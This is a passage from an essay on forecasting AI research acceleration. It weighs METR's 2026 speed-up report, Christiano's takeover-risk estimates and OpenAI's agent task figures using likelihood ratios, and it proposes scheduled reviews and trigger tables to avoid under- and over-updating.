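Even a constant tripling doesn't bring the date into 2027. To reach 2027, a forecaster has to expect progress to keep accelerating or think that less progress is needed than before. This arithmetic isn't exact, because Lifland's old forecast already included some future acceleration. But the 2027 date depends heavily on acceleration beyond the doubling that METR measured, and METR only warned of a significant risk of that.

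Mowshowitz also reports that Kokotajlo had put the chance of trends accelerating as they did at only about 4%. An event that unlikely should change a forecast a lot if it happened, but a surprising measurement is also more likely than usual to be mistaken. Suppose METR had an 80% chance of publishing a figure near 2 if progress really had accelerated that much, and a 10% chance if it hadn't. The likelihood ratio is then 8, which raises 4% to 25%. Kokotajlo had other evidence, and his 4% may have been too low, but someone who started at 4% and had only METR's report shouldn't have become nearly certain that progress had accelerated that much.

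Paul Christiano's warnings came in the same month, and many people took them as a second response to METR. Christiano helped invent the method that companies use to train chatbots on human feedback, and he sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. His reasons overlap only partly with METR's. In a lecture described in BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he pointed to October's mathematical results, which he thought surpassed the previous decade's, and asked what would happen if machine learning saw similar progress. He conceded that machine learning is messier and needs more computing power for experiments. He had told reporters in October, before METR published, that people would soon struggle to follow large parts of AI development.

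A reader who already updated on the mathematics in October shouldn't update again just because Christiano found it alarming. But his lectures add an argument linking mathematics to AI research, and the judgement of a careful person who may have seen evidence that outsiders haven't. Christiano and Wiblin (2026) make clear in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that Christiano was speaking only for himself.

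Christiano's numbers need to be read as carefully as anyone else's. In the lecture, he saw "material risk" of an AI takeover within six to 18 months and a high risk within three years. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, he gave "a reasonable chance" that AI much better than humans at almost everything would exist in a year. The one-in-three figure is Patel's summary, which Mowshowitz quotes in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. It refers to AI capable of overthrowing a government, assuming no slowdown, so a reader who remembers it as a one-in-three chance of a takeover has the forecast wrong.

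OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* (2026) that the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks its agents completed on their own rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded in 79% of cases at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for the systems that serve models to users, and OpenAI still calls humans central to the work. These figures come from a different company and use a different measure, so they deserve their own likelihood ratio, though a modest one. The rapid rise fits the fast view, but shares still below half also fit Naam's complaint that AI does much worse on real work than on benchmarks.

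November therefore brought two new sets of measurements, a few new arguments and many reactions. The AI Futures Project's dates are useful to someone who trusts its forecasters to interpret evidence, but treating them as another measurement alongside METR's report would count most of that report twice. News stories about the update, and other people's alarm at it, add no further evidence.

### When caution makes a forecast late

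Counting evidence carefully can lead a forecaster to update too little, because a person can find something wrong with every piece of it. Suppose news with a true likelihood ratio of 1.5 arrives every month for six months. A forecaster who starts at 20% should end at 74%. One who finds a reason each time to treat the ratio as 1.1 will end at 31%. No single discount looks unreasonable, but if the event happens, the second forecaster's Brier score will be worse, at 0.48 compared with 0.07 for the first.

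Mowshowitz thinks many people made this mistake in 2026. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI), he writes that he made only minor updates after METR's report because he had already made the major ones. Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the acceleration for months. The estimated speed-up was at least 1.5x in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, published six weeks earlier, and about 1.7x in the documentation for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5. METR reached 1.9x by adding models that Anthropic hadn't released.

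That question is hard to answer, because a rational forecaster shouldn't be able to predict which way their forecast will move next. Anyone who expected METR to confirm the companies' claims should have revised their forecast before it did. Suppose the Haiku figure had a likelihood ratio of 2, and METR's report had a ratio of 1.5 for someone who already knew that figure. A forecaster who updated on both as they came out would have gone from 20% to 33% and then to 43%. One who ignored the company's figure would have stayed at 20% until November and then gone to 43%. Until then, the second forecaster would have been 13 points too low, and they would have had less time to act.

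Earlier signs were public too, including the eightfold rise in merged code that Anthropic reported in June. Kwa, a METR researcher giving a personal opinion that some colleagues reject, tried to work out what this implied for researchers' total output. If researchers had spent half their time on work other than coding, and new code were useless without more of that work, even instant coding could only double the amount of code worth writing. So either much of the new code was worth little, or the other work limited output less than many had assumed.

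Some people used old evidence to dismiss new evidence. In a LessWrong thread by wunan, one contributor rejected the twofold uplift from AI that Anthropic staff reported, because METR's 2025 trial had shown that developers overestimate how much AI helps them. The trial justified lowering the number but not ignoring it, since the tools had changed. Anyone who applied the trial at full strength to every later report was counting one result many times as evidence of slow progress.

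The people who waited had good reasons. The early figures came from companies with something to sell, and an outside check is worth more than another announcement. There were also plausible explanations other than acceleration. In the spring, Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it was too early to tell, because Claude Mythos Preview was a single data point and might reflect an unusually large increase in training compute. METR's finding about compute later weakened that explanation, but nobody outside the companies could have known this in the spring. Some of the models METR examined finished training only in September or October, so part of the evidence didn't exist "months ago".

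Mowshowitz's criticism is fair when applied to people who gave the companies' figures no weight at all. Their distrust should have lowered the likelihood ratio, but not all the way to 1. In this case they were also wrong to suspect exaggeration, because KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's view that Anthropic's public August report had understated the acceleration.

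He also worries about the opposite error. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and thinks some people now expect superintelligence that year when it is only a serious possibility.

### Reviews and triggers

A forecaster can reduce both errors by scheduling reviews in advance, such as once a quarter, as the AI Futures Project now tries to do. Between reviews, the forecaster lists headlines with links to their primary sources. By the time of the review, several items will usually have turned out to describe the same event, and some will have been corrected. The review happens even when there has been no dramatic news, so the forecaster also has to add up evidence that seemed too minor to justify a revision on its own, including expected events that haven't happened.

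Triggers make the first of the five steps concrete. The table continues the example of a forecaster who gives a 20% chance that AI will do nearly all AI research by the end of 2028. The probabilities are invented.

| Event by May 2027 | Probability if the forecast is right | If it is wrong | New forecast if it happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents complete 60% of four-to-eight-hour research tasks | 80% | 50% | 29% | 9% |
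| Outside evaluators find that another leading company has doubled its pace | 75% | 30% | 38% | 8% |
| A well-known forecaster moves to an earlier date because of METR's 2026 report | 50% | 50% | 20% | 20% |

People tend to leave out the column for what happens if the event doesn't occur. Filling it in commits the forecaster to moving down as well as up, and it exposes events that have been given too much weight. If 8% seems absurdly low after one missing report, the two probabilities in that row are too far apart, and the 38% is too high as well. Better models would also make both of the first two events more likely, so a forecaster who sees both shouldn't multiply the full ratios.

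Triggers would have helped with Todd's problem in the spring. He could have written that he would conclude progress had accelerated if the next two models were also above the old trend without an unusual increase in compute. That rule would have kept him from overreacting to Mythos, and he would also have known when to stop waiting for more evidence.

Nobody can list every important event beforehand, so a sensible exception is to hold an unscheduled review when a primary source reports something the forecast gave less than a 5% chance. METR's report met that condition for Kokotajlo but not for Mowshowitz, so Kokotajlo had much more to revise that week. A quarterly schedule can also leave a forecast three months out of date, which hardly matters for an event expected in the 2040s but is a quarter of the remaining time for one expected in a year. Reviews should therefore become more frequent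 as the forecast date gets closer.
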